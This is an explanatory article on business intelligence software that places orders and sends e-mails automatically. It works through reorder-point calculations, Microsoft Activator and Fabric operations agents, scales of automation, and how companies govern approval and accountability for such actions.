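# Business Intelligence Software That Acts Automatically: How It Works and How Companies Should Govern It

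## What is business software that acts on its own findings, and where did it come from?

Business intelligence (BI) software gathers a company's data and turns it into reports, measures and alerts. Companies use it to follow sales, budgets, stock and customer behaviour. For most of the software's history, people read its reports and decided what to do next. Many current products also act on their own findings by placing purchase orders, sending e-mails to customers and suppliers, or starting other transactions. An automatic action is a transaction or message that software starts because of its own finding.

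### The parts of the system

*An Overview of Business Intelligence Technology*, a survey in the computing journal *Communications of the ACM*, defines BI software as a collection of decision support technologies for executives, managers and analysts. Decision support software helps people make decisions but leaves the decisions to them.

The data usually comes from several places. A retailer's tills, purchasing department and suppliers each keep records in their own formats, and one may count coffee in bags while another counts it in cases. Before anyone can compare the figures, the company has to copy them into one place, called a data warehouse, and reconcile them. Programs known as extract-transform-load tools do the copying and cleaning. Analysts then query the combined data to find out, for example, how this year's sales by region compare with last year's, or which customers placed an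 order last quarter that was at least 50% above the average.

A company's enterprise resource planning (ERP) system records and carries out its orders, stock movements, invoices and payments. A new entry there can send out a lorry. A data warehouse holds copies of these records, so analysts can query it without changing anything outside the office.

### One shop, from report to order

Suppose a grocery shop sells about ten bags of coffee a day. Its BI software produces a stock report every Monday, and this week's shows 75 bags. The manager knows the supplier needs four days to deliver and decides the order can wait until later in the week.

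After running out once or twice, the manager sets a threshold. Four days of sales come to forty bags, and twenty more will cover a busy week, so the shop should reorder when the count falls to sixty. That stock level is called the reorder point. EBSCO's reference article on the subject describes the reorder point as the main stock control method from before computers became common, and one that often let businesses run out anyway. The software now alerts the manager at sixty bags. The manager no longer has to study the report, but still has to choose a quantity, open the purchasing screen and order.

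Next the software also fills in an order for 100 bags from the usual supplier at today's price, which the manager can accept or reject with a button. The manager presses "accept" every time for some months and then changes a setting so that the order goes straight to the supplier. The software now follows a rule, an instruction of the form "when this event happens and this condition holds, do this". Here the event is a sale, the condition is that sixty bags or fewer remain and no order is already on its way, and the action is an order for 100 bags. (Without the part about orders already on their way, the rule would fire again at 59 bags, and again at 58.) The data and the arithmetic are the same as they were for the alert, but the manager no longer approves each order.

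### Two separate lines of software

Automatic ordering is older than modern BI software. IBM's *Inventory Control and Material Accounting* (1961), a manual first copyrighted in 1955, has a section on "The Automatic Reorder System". IBM later spent years on Retail IMPACT, a project to automate replenishment in department stores, chain stores and food chains. According to *Inventory management at store level for large distributors*, the researchers never expected one method to suit all merchandise. They sorted it into big-ticket items, fashion, staples and groceries, and acknowledged that these classes had no sharp boundaries. In the 1970s, IBM's 3660 supermarket checkout system could record sales of every barcoded product when linked to a mainframe. According to IBM's *Retail and point-of-sale systems*, it then "automatically reordered when necessary".

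All of these systems acted only on how much of a product was left and when to buy more. Later software covered more of the business. *Evolution of Manufacturing Planning and Control Systems*, by Rondeau and Litteral, traces five stages from reorder-point systems to the enterprise system. An important step was materials requirements planning, which works backwards from a production schedule to the materials a factory needs and when it needs them. SAP's *What is material requirements planning (MRP)?* describes how software makers then joined the modules for sales, stock, purchasing and production to finance and accounting. One system could then hold both an order and its effects on the company's accounts.

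Analysis software developed largely apart from this. The phrase "business intelligence system" goes back to a 1958 article by Hans Peter Luhn, an IBM researcher. *The Real Pioneer of Business Intelligence (and BI 2.0)?* (Elliott, 2007) reprints it. Luhn described a machine that would abstract each new document, compare it with a profile of the interests of people at each "action point" in the organisation, and notify those it matched. They could then dial in to request the abstract or the full text. Luhn defined intelligence partly by its use, as grasping facts "in such a way as to guide action towards a desired goal", but left the action to people. Luhn's influence on today's products is doubtful. A fiftieth-anniversary article in SupplyChainBrain traces them mainly to the computer modelling of the 1960s that lay behind decision support. The modern use of the term dates from 1989, when,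 according to INFORMS (2010), the professional society for operations research, Howard Dresner applied it to improving business decisions with "fact-based support systems".

In *Automated Decision Making Comes of Age* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2005), Thomas Davenport and Jeanne Harris describe the resulting gap between making a decision and carrying it out. The decision support tools of the 1970s helped managers report, analyse and interpret data, but they generally needed skilled users, and companies usually did not connect them to the applications that ran the business. A manager would reach a decision with one program and then carry it out with another, if a computer could help at all.

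### How the two lines joined

Data warehouses inherited this gap. They were passive, so an analyst had to ask the question, read the answer, decide what to do, and then act. Thomas Thalhammer worked on a remedy as a doctoral project from January 1999 to January 2002, with Schrefl and, on a 2001 paper, Mohania as co-authors. They named it the active data warehouse.

They started from the event-condition-action rule, the kind of rule that orders the shop's coffee. The University of Linz's *Active Data Warehouses* project description explains that such rules already worked well in transaction systems, including systems for managing physical warehouses, but nobody had yet used them to automate routine analysis. The project's "analysis rules" did so. When an event occurs, the rule runs the analysis that an analyst would have run across the company's data, applies decision criteria that people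 have set in advance, and carries out the result as a transaction in the operational system. For example, a rule might run at the end of each month, compare coffee sales in every city with the same month a year earlier, and cut the price wherever sales have dropped by a fifth. This comparison needs data from other cities and the previous year, which the shop's till does not have.

The project also dealt with how a rule should determine the product, shop and quantity for its action. Its report, *Active Data Warehouses* (2001), is otherwise modest in scope, focusing on decisions that come up often and for which "well established decision procedures are available". The researchers outlined a way to build the system on existing databases, but a design doesn't show whether companies that adopted it made better decisions.

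Commercial versions had to handle a very different load. TechTarget's *Active data warehousing explained and examined* contrasts the older warehouse, which answers a small number of very complex queries a day, with an active one, which may answer millions of simple ones. Its example is the British insurer Norwich Union, which fitted cars with satellite positioning devices and sold insurance from two cents a mile. Every day an active warehouse analysed every trip by every customer, and the results went to the billing system, which produced a monthly bill based on the distance, time of travel and type of road.

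By 2005 Davenport and Harris thought that automated decisions had finally arrived, after decades of false starts. They describe newer applications in which nobody has to spot a problem or start an analysis. The company builds the decision into the normal flow of work, and the system picks up the data, applies codified logic and decides with very little human involvement. CIO's *Decision Evolution*, a column that draws on Harris's research, gives the airlines' seat-pricing systems of the early 1980s as the original case. Later systems decide whether to grant a loan, what to charge a particular customer or which delivery truck to reroute. These decisions are frequent, fast and well structured, much like the ones the Linz researchers had in mind. The column also predicts far fewer entry-level jobs that call for judgment and calculation. Davenport and Harris expected more consistent decisions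 and lower labour costs, but they argued from cases, and both had worked at Accenture, a consultancy with an interest in selling such projects, so their claims call for some caution.

The next label, "closed-loop" BI, meant feeding the results of analysis back into the running of the business. In *Towards a Closed-Loop Business Intelligence Framework* (2008), Mangisengi and Huynh argued that faster reports, dashboards and alerts were not enough by themselves. They also pointed out that the warehouse stores final counts but not the steps in between, so a company can see how many orders failed but not at which step. They proposed a second store that recorded each activity in a process, with its actor, duration and cost. Their prototype automated only the loading of data into the warehouse, which happened whenever a process reached a given state. Managers still had to make any changes to the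 process.

Makers of reporting tools later built rule engines into them. Activator, a feature of Microsoft's data platform Fabric, watches data for a condition and then sends an alert or starts an action, and users can set it up without writing code. From late 2025 the same kinds of product gained AI agents, which use a language model to choose and carry out steps towards a goal by operating other software. Whiting (2026), in *The Coolest Data Analytics Companies Of The 2026 Big Data 100*, called the rush to build in such features the biggest trend of the year among analytics vendors. Russo, in *Zoho Analytics goes agentic*, reports that by November 2026 the BI product Zoho Analytics let customers set up an agent that finds a problem in the data and triggers a predefined process. In the Linz design, Thalhammer's analysts had to spell out the event, condition and action of each rule, whereas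 a user of Microsoft's "operations agents" describes a business goal and gives instructions in ordinary language, and the software writes the monitoring rules.

### Informing, recommending and acting

Sellers and buyers of these products often fail to distinguish between reports, recommendations and automatic actions. A simple test is to ask what happens if nobody does anything. If the shop's manager ignores a stock report, the shop runs out of coffee. The same happens if the manager ignores a draft order, because the order is never sent. If the manager ignores an automatic order, the coffee still arrives and the shop has to pay for it.

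The test also settles some borderline cases. An alert is a report, even an urgent one, and so is an e-mail from the software to the manager. An e-mail from the software to the supplier is an action, because it leaves the company before anyone there has read it. A draft order that goes out at noon unless somebody cancels it is a delayed action.

Product descriptions can blur the difference between software that recommends an action and software that takes it. TechTarget's article imagines a customer who phones a bank to complain about a $25 overdraft charge. The active warehouse checks whether the customer is profitable and would "either automatically make the decision" or give the employee strong advice. The article treats the two as nearly equivalent, but they differ a good deal for the customer, since an employee who receives advice can still listen to the customer's explanation. Microsoft's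 operations agents are a more recent example. Techzine's *Microsoft introduces Fabric IQ* reported in 2025 that the agent "automatically executes actions", and added that companies choose what runs automatically and what needs manual control. Microsoft's *Improving operational efficiency with operations agents in Real-Time Intelligence* describes an agent that sends a user its recommendation in a chat window and acts only after that person approves it. Whether an "agent" recommends or acts can therefore depend on a setting that someone in the company chose.

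### Who acts when a company acts

Such choices matter legally because a company can act only through human beings, so the law has to settle whose decisions count as the company's. A company is a legal person, which means it can own property, make contracts, owe money and go to court in its own name, separately from its shareholders. Shareholders elect a board of directors, which directs the business. In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, the statute gives the board that role and requires every director to be a human being. The board appoints officers, such as the chief executive and the chief financial officer, who run the company from day to day. Officers pass narrower powers to managers, and managers to staff. A purchasing buyer might have authority to order goods up to $5,000 and need a signature for anything larger.

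Each handover leaves somebody relying on people they cannot fully watch. *Self-Driving Corporations?* (2020) explains much of core corporate law as a response to one case of this problem, in which shareholders who each hold a small stake cannot easily work together to monitor the managers who control the company's assets.

Software usually enters at the end of the chain. Someone gives a program a user account and permission to create orders, much as a manager gives a new buyer a login and a spending limit. But the buyer can question an order that looks odd and can be fired for a bad one. The program is not a legal person and faces no penalty for its mistakes.

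One Hong Kong company gave a program named Vital a place on its board. Vital never became a director under Hong Kong law, as Moeslein points out in *Robots in the Boardroom*, although many people hailed it as the world's first artificial intelligence company director. The human directors treated it as a board member with observer status, and at first it did not have an equal vote on all financial decisions.

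So the authority behind an automatic order comes from people, even when none of them saw the order. Suppose the coffee shop belongs to a chain of four hundred, and someone at headquarters types 1,000 into the rule instead of 100. By morning the software has ordered 1,000 bags for every branch that ran low the day before. Who oversees these actions, deciding which rules may run, setting their limits, watching the results and stopping them when they go wrong? And who is accountable for them to the supplier who wants payment and the shareholders who bear the loss?

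## How does a number in a report become a purchase order or an e-mail?

An automatic order usually passes through three programs. The first stores the figures and tests a rule against them, the second sends the result to the enterprise system, and the enterprise system writes the order. For example, a retailer might stock 500 similar items, sell about 40 units of each a day, and pay its supplier $25 a unit.

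### When to order, and how much

The coffee shop's manager simply added twenty bags for a busy week. A retailer with good sales records can calculate that margin from four figures for each item.

Average demand is 40 units a day. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical day strays from the average, is 12 units. If sales follow the usual bell curve, about two days in three fall between 28 and 52. The delivery time is five days. The service level is 95%, meaning that the retailer wants a 95% chance that its stock will last until the delivery arrives. The reorder point is then:

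reorder point = daily demand × delivery time + 1.645 × standard deviation × √delivery time

= 40 × 5 + 1.645 × 12 × √5

= 200 + 44

≈ 244 units

The 200 is what the retailer expects to sell while it waits for a delivery. If it ordered only when stock fell to 200, it would run out before about half of its deliveries. The other 44 units are the safety stock. The formula uses a square root because busy and quiet days partly cancel out, so the uncertainty over five days is about 27 units rather than 60. The 1.645 comes from the bell curve, where 95% of outcomes fall below 1.645 standard deviations above the average.

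The 95% means that one in twenty waits for new stock ends with an empty shelf. The shortfall then averages about eleven units, so the retailer misses fewer than two sales in a thousand, not the one in twenty that people often assume.

The formula also assumes that each day's sales are independent of the last and that the supplier always takes exactly five days. If the delivery time instead has a standard deviation of one day, the safety stock rises from 44 units to 79 and the reorder point to 279, because variation in delivery time adds more uncertainty here than variation in sales. The five days must also cover the whole time from the sale that takes the stock down to the reorder point until the goods are on the shelf. An order may wait most of a day for the nightly run, so a planner who counted only the supplier's five days should have counted six and set the reorder point at 288.

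How much to order is a separate choice. This retailer orders ten days' forecast demand for an item, which is 400 units, or $10,000. It therefore reorders each item about every ten days, which means ordering about 50 of its 500 items on an average night, at a total cost of $500,000.

Nobody at the retailer picks that total. It follows from the settings, and a small change to one of them can change it a lot. If someone raises a setting from ten days' demand to twenty, the software orders $1 million of goods a night for ten nights, then almost nothing for the next ten. After the first ten nights, the retailer has bought $5 million more stock than it would have under the old setting.

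### From the figure to the rule

Microsoft's Activator is a convenient example because Microsoft has published manuals that explain how each step works. The manuals describe what the software should do, but they don't show how reliably it does it.

Activator handles all data as a series of events. According to Microsoft's *What is Fabric Activator?*, an event is an observation with a time, an identifier and some values, such as "item 317, Tuesday night, 238 units". Sensors can produce several events a second. A report in Power BI, Microsoft's reporting tool, produces them only when its data refreshes, which may be once a day or once a week, so the rule can't react to a new number until the next refresh. Our retailer refreshes its stock report every night.

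Activator then groups the events by object, meaning the thing the company wants to follow. Someone picks a column to identify each object, here the item number, and Activator collects all events with the same number and tests the rule on each item separately. The retailer therefore needs only one rule for its 500 items. If someone picked the supplier number by mistake, Activator would combine readings of different items, and a sequence such as 410, 238, 390 would look like one item that keeps running low.

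According to Microsoft's *Detection settings in Activator*, a rule's condition can apply to each reading or to a summary of them, such as the average over a window of ten seconds to 24 hours. The condition can also require something to be true several times in a row. A rule can have up to three filters, and an event must pass all of them. The retailer could use a filter to skip any item that already has an order on its way.

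### Rules with and without memory

Microsoft calls a rule such as "Is less than 244" stateless because it checks each reading by itself. A rule such as "Decreases below 244" is stateful because it compares each reading with the one before it, so Activator has to store the earlier value for every item.

Item 317's stock is 262 units on Monday night and 238 on Tuesday, then 199, 161, 118 and 80 on the following nights, before a delivery arrives on Sunday. A rule with the condition "decreases below 244" fires once, on Tuesday, when the stock crosses that line. A rule with the condition "is less than 244" fires every night from Tuesday to Saturday, because the stock stays below 244. If each firing places an order, the retailer buys 2,000 units for $50,000 when it needed 400 for $10,000.

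Activator's overview says the software suppresses repeated triggers by requiring a value to cross a threshold, not just stay below it. This is true only of stateful conditions, which keep track of earlier values. Microsoft's troubleshooting advice says stateless conditions are the likely cause of repeated triggers and recommends switching to stateful ones.

A company can catch this mistake before it costs anything by using Activator's preview, which shows how often a rule would have fired on past data. The retailer should see about 50 firings a night. With the stateless condition it would see about 250, because each item spends roughly five nights out of every ten below the reorder point.

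The preview counts firings but does not run the action, so a rule that orders 400 cases instead of 400 units would still show a normal count. A user in Microsoft Fabric Community's *real-time intelligence* forum asked for a way to replay past events through the whole rule with the actions switched off, to see which action each firing would have started, with what values and how many duplicates. The user also proposed comparing an edited rule with the current one over the previous week before publishing the change.

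A rule that remembers past stock levels and orders only when an item drops below the threshold will miss items that were already below it when the rule was turned on. If the retailer turns the rule on one Monday, about half its items will already be below 244, and somebody will have to order by hand those that have no order on the way.

### From the rule to the purchase order

When a rule fires, Activator can send an e-mail or a chat message itself, or start a data job inside Fabric. To reach other systems, it starts a flow in Power Automate, Microsoft's tool for linking steps in different programs. Microsoft's *Activate custom actions (Power Automate flows)* mentions ticketing systems and line-of-business applications, which include enterprise systems, as targets.

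For item 317, the flow receives the item number and the stock figure, signs in to the enterprise system with a user account, and submits an order for 400 units. The enterprise system looks up the supplier and the agreed price, gives the order a number, records that the company expects to owe $10,000, and sends the order to the supplier. Until the order is sent, a buyer can still delete it without telling anyone.

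Activator doesn't wait for any of this. It passes on the details of the event and goes back to monitoring, which Microsoft presents as an advantage because the software can then handle many events at once. As a result, Activator has no record of whether an order exists. If it can't start the flow, it e-mails an error code. If the flow starts and then fails, perhaps because the account's password has expired, the failure appears in Power Automate's log, which the person who wrote the rule may never check.

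A user called Akshay3071 reported a similar problem on Microsoft's support forum. Notifications from a rule meant to fire every ten minutes were arriving inconsistently. A support agent replied that the rule's history showed it firing on time, so the fault seemed to lie in delivery. One complaint doesn't show how common this is, but it does show that a rule can fire on schedule while its messages go missing.

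If a rule fires only on a crossing, one failed flow can leave an item without an order until someone notices. On Tuesday night the rule fires for item 317, the flow fails, and no order is placed. On Wednesday the stock is 199, but it was already below 244 the day before, so the rule doesn't fire again. It can't fire until the stock has risen back above 244, which won't happen without an order. The 238 units left on Tuesday night last about six days. If a shop worker sees the empty shelf the following Monday and orders by hand, the retailer waits five more days and loses about 200 sales of that item. If the flow failed because of an expired password, every other order since Tuesday would have failed too. By Monday the retailer would have about 300 items with no order on its way, and most of them would still look fine on the shelf.

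Software limits can have the same effect. Microsoft caps the number of actions a rule may start, and Activator may delay or cancel any above the cap. For data jobs inside Fabric, the limit is 50 a minute per user. Our retailer averages 50 orders a night, all from a single refresh, so if it placed them through such jobs, it would exceed the limit on nearly half of all nights. Flows are limited to 10,000 an hour per rule. That protects Microsoft's servers but does very little to limit the customer's spending, since 10,000 orders at $10,000 each come to $100 million.

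The retailer can avoid most of this trouble by having the rule test the total of units in stock and units on order instead. On Tuesday the total for item 317 is 238, so the rule fires. If the order goes through, Wednesday's total is 599 and the rule doesn't fire. If the order fails, Wednesday's total is 199 and the rule fires again. The rule doesn't have to record what it has already ordered, because the enterprise system keeps a list of open orders. The planning runs built into enterprise systems usually work this way, recalculating from current stock and open orders each time.

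| Condition, tested every night | Orders for one item while it waits for delivery | If the enterprise system never writes the order |
|---|---|---|
| Stock is less than 244 | Five, costing $50,000 | The rule fires again the next night |
| Stock decreases below 244 | One, costing $10,000 | The rule does not fire again |
| Stock plus units on order is less than 244 | One, costing $10,000 | The rule fires again the next night |

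This design depends on an up-to-date list of open orders. If new orders take two days to show up in the report, the rule will order the same items again. The rule also counts an order as placed once the enterprise system has recorded it, even if the supplier never received it.

Activator does have a condition that could help with that. It fires when expected data fails to arrive, and Microsoft suggests it for shipments whose status nobody has updated in time. The retailer could use it to alert a buyer about any order that the supplier hasn't confirmed within a day. The same condition would detect when the nightly stock figures stop arriving, which otherwise looks the same as a night with nothing to order.

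### Checking the supplier's answer

Enterprise systems can also process suppliers' replies to purchase orders. SAP, a German maker of such systems, describes how the Danish wholesaler Lemvigh-Müller handles order confirmations. The company places about 175,000 purchase orders a year with more than 2,000 suppliers. Some suppliers confirm through a direct electronic link, but around 60% of confirmations arrive as documents such as PDF files, and a buyer used to have to open each one and compare it with the order.

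Lemvigh-Müller now uses three AI agents, one after another, to check order confirmations. The first sorts the incoming e-mail and picks out the confirmations. The second extracts the prices, quantities and delivery dates from each document. The third compares them with the purchase order in SAP's system. If they match, the process continues without anyone reading the document; otherwise, the software flags the order for a member of staff.

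The project began when a project manager in the purchasing department tried matching one confirmation to its order with ChatGPT, and the system was in daily use ten weeks later. Frederik Aakerlund, the company's IT director, says that earlier attempts with conventional automation had not worked as hoped, and he credits the division into separate agents for the improvement. The company expects to free the equivalent of three to four full-time jobs, and it also catches price differences before the final invoice. So far the agents cover only some supplier inboxes, and according to SAP's article, which promotes its own product, it is too early to measure the effect on error rates. The article also doesn't report how often the agents pass a confirmation they should have flagged.

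The two kinds of automation start from different events, so they can catch different problems. Activator starts from a stock figure and stops following the order once the flow has begun. Lemvigh-Müller's agents start from a supplier's e-mail, so they would detect that a supplier had confirmed 40 units when the order was for 400, which Activator would not. But an order that never left the company produces no confirmation, so a process that begins with incoming mail can't detect it. To find it, someone has to compare the list of orders with the list of confirmations.

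### When a language model writes the rules

With Activator, a person builds each rule by choosing a column, a condition and a threshold. Microsoft's operations agents instead use a language model to write the rules. The user gives the agent a goal, instructions, a database to watch and a list of actions it may use. The model sets out its rules in what Microsoft calls a playbook, along with the objects to follow and the columns that hold their values.

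NaufalPrawironegoro (2026), in *Microsoft Fabric Operations Agent Step by Step Walkthrough*, builds a very small agent. Its goal is to monitor a company's data pipelines, the scheduled jobs that copy data from one place to another, and to alert someone when they fail. Its instructions name the table to watch and the status that counts as a failure. From the goal and instructions, the model identifies pipeline runs as the objects to track and finds which columns hold each run's status and identifying number. The agent's only action is a Power Automate flow that sends an e-mail. NaufalPrawironegoro advises checking every column and threshold in the playbook, because the model sometimes misreads what the user meant.

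Once someone starts the agent, it runs ordinary database queries about every five minutes. The language model wrote these queries beforehand, and an analyst can read them. The model runs again only when a query finds a match. It summarises the data, picks an action from the list by its name and description, fills in the values, and sends a message in Teams, Microsoft's chat program. According to Microsoft's *Operations agent actions*, the recipient can change the values before answering Yes or No. If the answer is Yes, the agent starts the flow with the permissions of whoever created it, even if somebody else approved the action.

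The retailer couldn't just tell such an agent to keep popular items in stock. Microsoft's *Operations agent best practices and limitations* advises users to replace words like "low" with a number, and explains that the model otherwise suggests thresholds from its general knowledge. Its example is a pH below 7 for "acidic conditions", where general knowledge is enough because the threshold is the same everywhere. But the low-stock threshold of 244 units for item 317 depends on this retailer's sales, supplier and service level, so somebody still has to calculate it and put it in the instructions.

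The agent also cannot test two conditions together, such as low stock and no order on its way, which the coffee shop's simple rule required. The retailer can get round this limit by having its database add stock and units on order into one column for the agent to watch.

An approval request also expires after three days. If the request for item 317 arrives when the stock is at 244 and the manager is away, it will expire with 124 units left, about three days' supply. A new order takes five days, so even if the manager comes back that evening and orders by hand, the shelf will be empty for about two days. Fifty items a night also means fifty requests a night. After a long weekend, the manager would find 150 or more waiting and would have to answer the oldest quickly, before they expire.

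A user who tires of being asked for approval can make a rule autonomous, and the agent then acts without asking. This removes the delay, because the flow starts within minutes of the query that found the match. How much discretion a company should give the agent, however, depends on more than convenience.

Stopping the agent doesn't stop everything it has started. Microsoft's *Operations agent transparency note* explains that the stop command ends monitoring and prevents new actions, but flows already under way run as separate processes that users have to manage in other programs. A manager who stops the agent at 9 a.m. because of a strange order at 8:55 must still check Power Automate, and then the enterprise system, to find out whether the order went out.

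According to the note, Microsoft's tests confirmed that the agent consistently identifies the right objects and chooses suitable actions, but the note gives no error rates. It also warns that the written description of the agent's behaviour may be inaccurate, because a language model produces that too. A careful company would therefore check the queries rather than rely on the description. *Microsoft Fabric Goes Agentic* (2026), by the training company Enterprise DNA, reports that operations agents left their trial phase in July 2026 and suggests stock thresholds as a realistic use. Microsoft's instructions for the agent's actions still label the feature a preview.

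By mid-2026 Microsoft was also offering a preview connection that lets an AI assistant create Activator rules and start actions from a conversation. Another preview feature adds an approval step to a data pipeline. The pipeline pauses for a reviewer to respond in Outlook or Teams, then takes a different path depending on whether the reviewer approved, rejected or did not respond. A rule that an assistant wrote can start a pipeline that waits for a person, but only if someone has added the approval step.

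### The e-mail to customers

A discount offer follows nearly the same process as an order. Microsoft's examples for Activator include running ads when a shop's sales decline and contacting customers who had a bad experience.

Suppose sales of item 317 drop from 40 a day to 10. The rule still orders 400 more units when the stock falls to 244. By the time they arrive, the retailer has sold only 50, so it holds 594. Normally the stock never gets much above 444. The retailer has a second rule for excess stock, which fires when the stock has been above 450 for seven nightly readings in a row. On the seventh night there are 534 units left, and the rule starts a flow that offers the item at $30 instead of $40 to the 6,000 customers who have bought it before.

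The company needs the flow because Activator's built-in e-mail can only reach addresses inside the company. That restriction keeps an ordinary alert from going to customers by accident, and the company loses that protection when it connects the flow to its mailing program. The flow finds the customers, fills a template with each customer's name, the item, the price and an end date, and sends the messages.

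A mistake in a purchase order is easier to catch and undo than one in an e-mail offer. The enterprise system has a record of the supplier and the agreed price, so it can reject an order that doesn't match. A mailing program can check that an address is valid, but it has no record to check the $30 against. If someone types $3.00 in the template, all 6,000 customers will receive the wrong amount. The retailer can also call a supplier the next morning and ask to cancel an order, but it can't take back an e-mail that customers have already received.

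Even with the right price, the rule does not compare the number of offers with the stock. If one customer in ten buys a unit, the retailer needs 600 units and has 534.

The discount also lowers the stock figure that triggers the ordering rule. As customers use the discount, stock falls below 244 and the software orders another 400 units, which is forty days' supply at ten sales a day. Stock climbs back above 450, and after it has stayed there for a week, the retailer sends out another discount. Both rules work as written, so the cycle continues until someone lowers the figure of 40 units a day in the formula. Forecasting software that learns from recent sales might not help, because it would treat the extra sales from the discount as a rise in demand and order more.

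## How much do these systems decide for themselves?

The retailer's ordering and discount rules can trigger each other for months without anyone's approval, but neither rule makes a choice. Someone at the retailer chose the thresholds, the 400 units and the $30 price beforehand. Vendors often call such software autonomous. They use the same word for an AI agent that compares suppliers, calculates a quantity and writes the order, then waits for a manager to approve it.

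There are two separate measures of how much these systems decide for themselves. One is whether the software waits for a person before acting. The other is discretion, meaning how far the software chooses what to do instead of following a fixed rule.

A crude way to measure a system's discretion is to count the different orders it could place given the same data. When stock of item 317 is at 238 units, the reorder rule can place only one order, for 400 units from the usual supplier. An agent that can choose any of four suppliers and any quantity up to 1,000 can place 4,000 different orders. Forecasting software is somewhere in between. It calculates the quantity from recent sales instead of using one that a person set in advance, but the same sales history normally produces the same quantity, and a planner can check the calculation. The count doesn't measure how much money is at risk, since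 a rule with no discretion can still order ten times too much if its author typed an extra zero.

### Scales of automation

The best-known scale of automation has ten levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's AI agents by risk, traces it to Sheridan and Verplank, who devised it for people operating underwater machines from a distance. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a revised version in 2000. At its first level the person does everything. At the fourth the computer suggests one course of action, at the fifth it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at the sixth it gives the person a limited time to veto the action, as with an order that goes out at noon unless somebody cancels it. At the seventh the computer acts and then informs the person, and at the tenth it acts and ignores the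 person.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also argued that one number can't describe a whole system, because a computer may do nearly all of one kind of work and none of another. They rated four kinds separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. The coffee shop automated them in roughly that order as it moved from the report to the alert, the draft order and finally the automatic order. Where mistakes could do serious harm, the researchers were more willing to automate gathering and analysing than deciding. They wanted designers to consider how automation affects the people left in charge, who may lose track of the situation, grow complacent or forget how to do the job.

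Their scale rates how people and machines divide the work while the system runs. A reorder rule therefore scores high on all four kinds of work because no one takes part, even though the person who wrote it made every decision weeks earlier. An agent that makes its own choices and acts on them immediately gets the same score.

Writers on company law use a coarser division into assisted, augmented and autonomous systems. Software assists when it supplies information to people who decide, augments when it reaches a decision together with people, and is autonomous when it decides alone. Kindylidi (2020), in *Smart Companies*, describes three similar stages for the boardroom, according to how directors use the software's advice. In the first, the directors review the information separately and make up their own minds. In the second, they follow the advice but can depart from it if they recognise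 that it is faulty or unfair. In the third, which Kindylidi treats as a future possibility, the software runs the company without people.

The same program with the same settings can be at the first stage or the second, depending on whether the directors still do their own review. A company can therefore hand over a decision to the software without anyone choosing to. Kindylidi notes that this change can happen unofficially, because the company has come to trust the software or because decisions have to be quick.

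*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. At level 1, the user is an operator who plans the work and asks the agent for help. At level 2, the user and agent collaborate. At level 3, the agent leads and consults the user for expertise and preferences. At level 4, the user is an approver who signs off on consequential steps and clears obstacles such as a missing password. At level 5, the user observes, and can read an activity log or stop everything with an emergency switch.

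Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on the tools an agent has. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching has low agency and high autonomy. This comes close to the difference between discretion and unasked action, but an agent can have powerful tools without having discretion. The reorder rule, for example, has an account that can spend $10,000 an order, but it doesn't choose how to use it.

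Other scales measure different things under the same name. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several, including one that runs from a single automated task to every task done without oversight. A reorder rule that has run unattended for ten years is near the bottom of that scale but at the top of Feng and colleagues' scale. Level names are also inconsistent, since "consultant" refers to the user in Feng and colleagues' scheme and to the AI in another. A company policy that permits agents "up to level 3" therefore needs to name the scale it uses.

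Four systems that the retailer might run show where the measures part:

| System | Does the action wait for a person? | What does the software choose? | Kinds of work automated | Level on the scale of Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock alert | A person has to place the order | Nothing | Gathering, analysing | 1 (operator) |
| Reorder rule | No | Nothing | All four | 5 (observer) |
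| AI agent with approval | Yes | Supplier, quantity, timing | Gathering, analysing, most of deciding, and acting once a person agrees | 4 (approver) |
| AI agent without approval | No | Supplier, quantity, timing | All four | 5 (observer) |

The reorder rule and the agent that orders without approval have the same level of autonomy, but they need quite different supervision. The retailer can check the rule thoroughly once, because it will keep working the same way. Checking the agent's past orders gives much weaker assurance about its next ones.

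### What companies run in 2026

Enterprise software vendors now sell software that makes decisions. Oracle (2026) announced finance and supply chain applications that "can make and execute decisions within business processes". According to TechTarget's *How agentic AI can transform ERP for your business*, Oracle, SAP, Microsoft and Workday all distinguish between copilots, which only recommend, and agents, which act with little human input. The analysts in the article think progress has been more gradual than vendors' marketing suggests. Brian Sommer, an enterprise software consultant, finds that today's agents ease parts of people's workloads without eliminating whole roles.

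A system described as acting "autonomously" may still need outside approval. Coupa (2026), which makes software for managing company spending, says its payment agent "autonomously ran" fourteen batches containing 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in five weeks. CFOtech takes these figures to come from a single customer, though Coupa's wording doesn't make that clear. The agent checks each invoice against what the company approved and groups the payments, work a person would otherwise do by hand. But as PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* points out, a human or a separate system must approve the release before any money moves.

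Whoever releases the payments makes about three decisions a week, each covering 171 payments worth $1.4 million on average. Spending one minute on each payment would take nearly three hours a batch. Coupa also reports that one company saved $2,000 in staff costs in a week for about $27 in AI credits. That saving would probably not last if the person releasing the money repeated the agent's checks.

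The words "or a separate system" also matter, because a customer could in principle have one program accept the invoice, another put it in a batch and a third release the money. Every step would then wait for an approval, but none of the approvals would come from a person. Coupa's September 2026 release includes another agent that automates the decision to approve or reject an invoice by comparing it with its attachments. Coupa's figures don't show whether any customer has automated every step.

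Coupa's sourcing agent goes a step further, because it helps determine whether anyone gets asked. Lombardo (2026), in *The Agentic Enterprise Is Here*, explains that the agent takes a purchase request, checks company policy and either publishes an invitation for suppliers to bid or sends it to the purchasing team with a reason. Lombardo, who is Coupa's product chief, promises "a human always in the loop". When the agent publishes the invitation itself, though, suppliers may see it before the team does, so the human may only be able to read the record afterwards. (The 80% cut in processing time that Coupa advertises for this is a target.)

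*Flowr* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes a supermarket system in much more detail than any vendor does. The system is a proof of concept built with a large chain, and it has six AI agents for forecasting, stock monitoring, purchasing, supplier contact, distribution and exceptions. The researchers evaluated two of them. In one trial, the purchasing agent drafted orders worth $30,203 for eight products and marked two for special attention. Supply chain managers rated its drafts 4.7 out of 5 for correctness, completeness and usability, but that rating doesn't show whether the shops ran out of stock less often.

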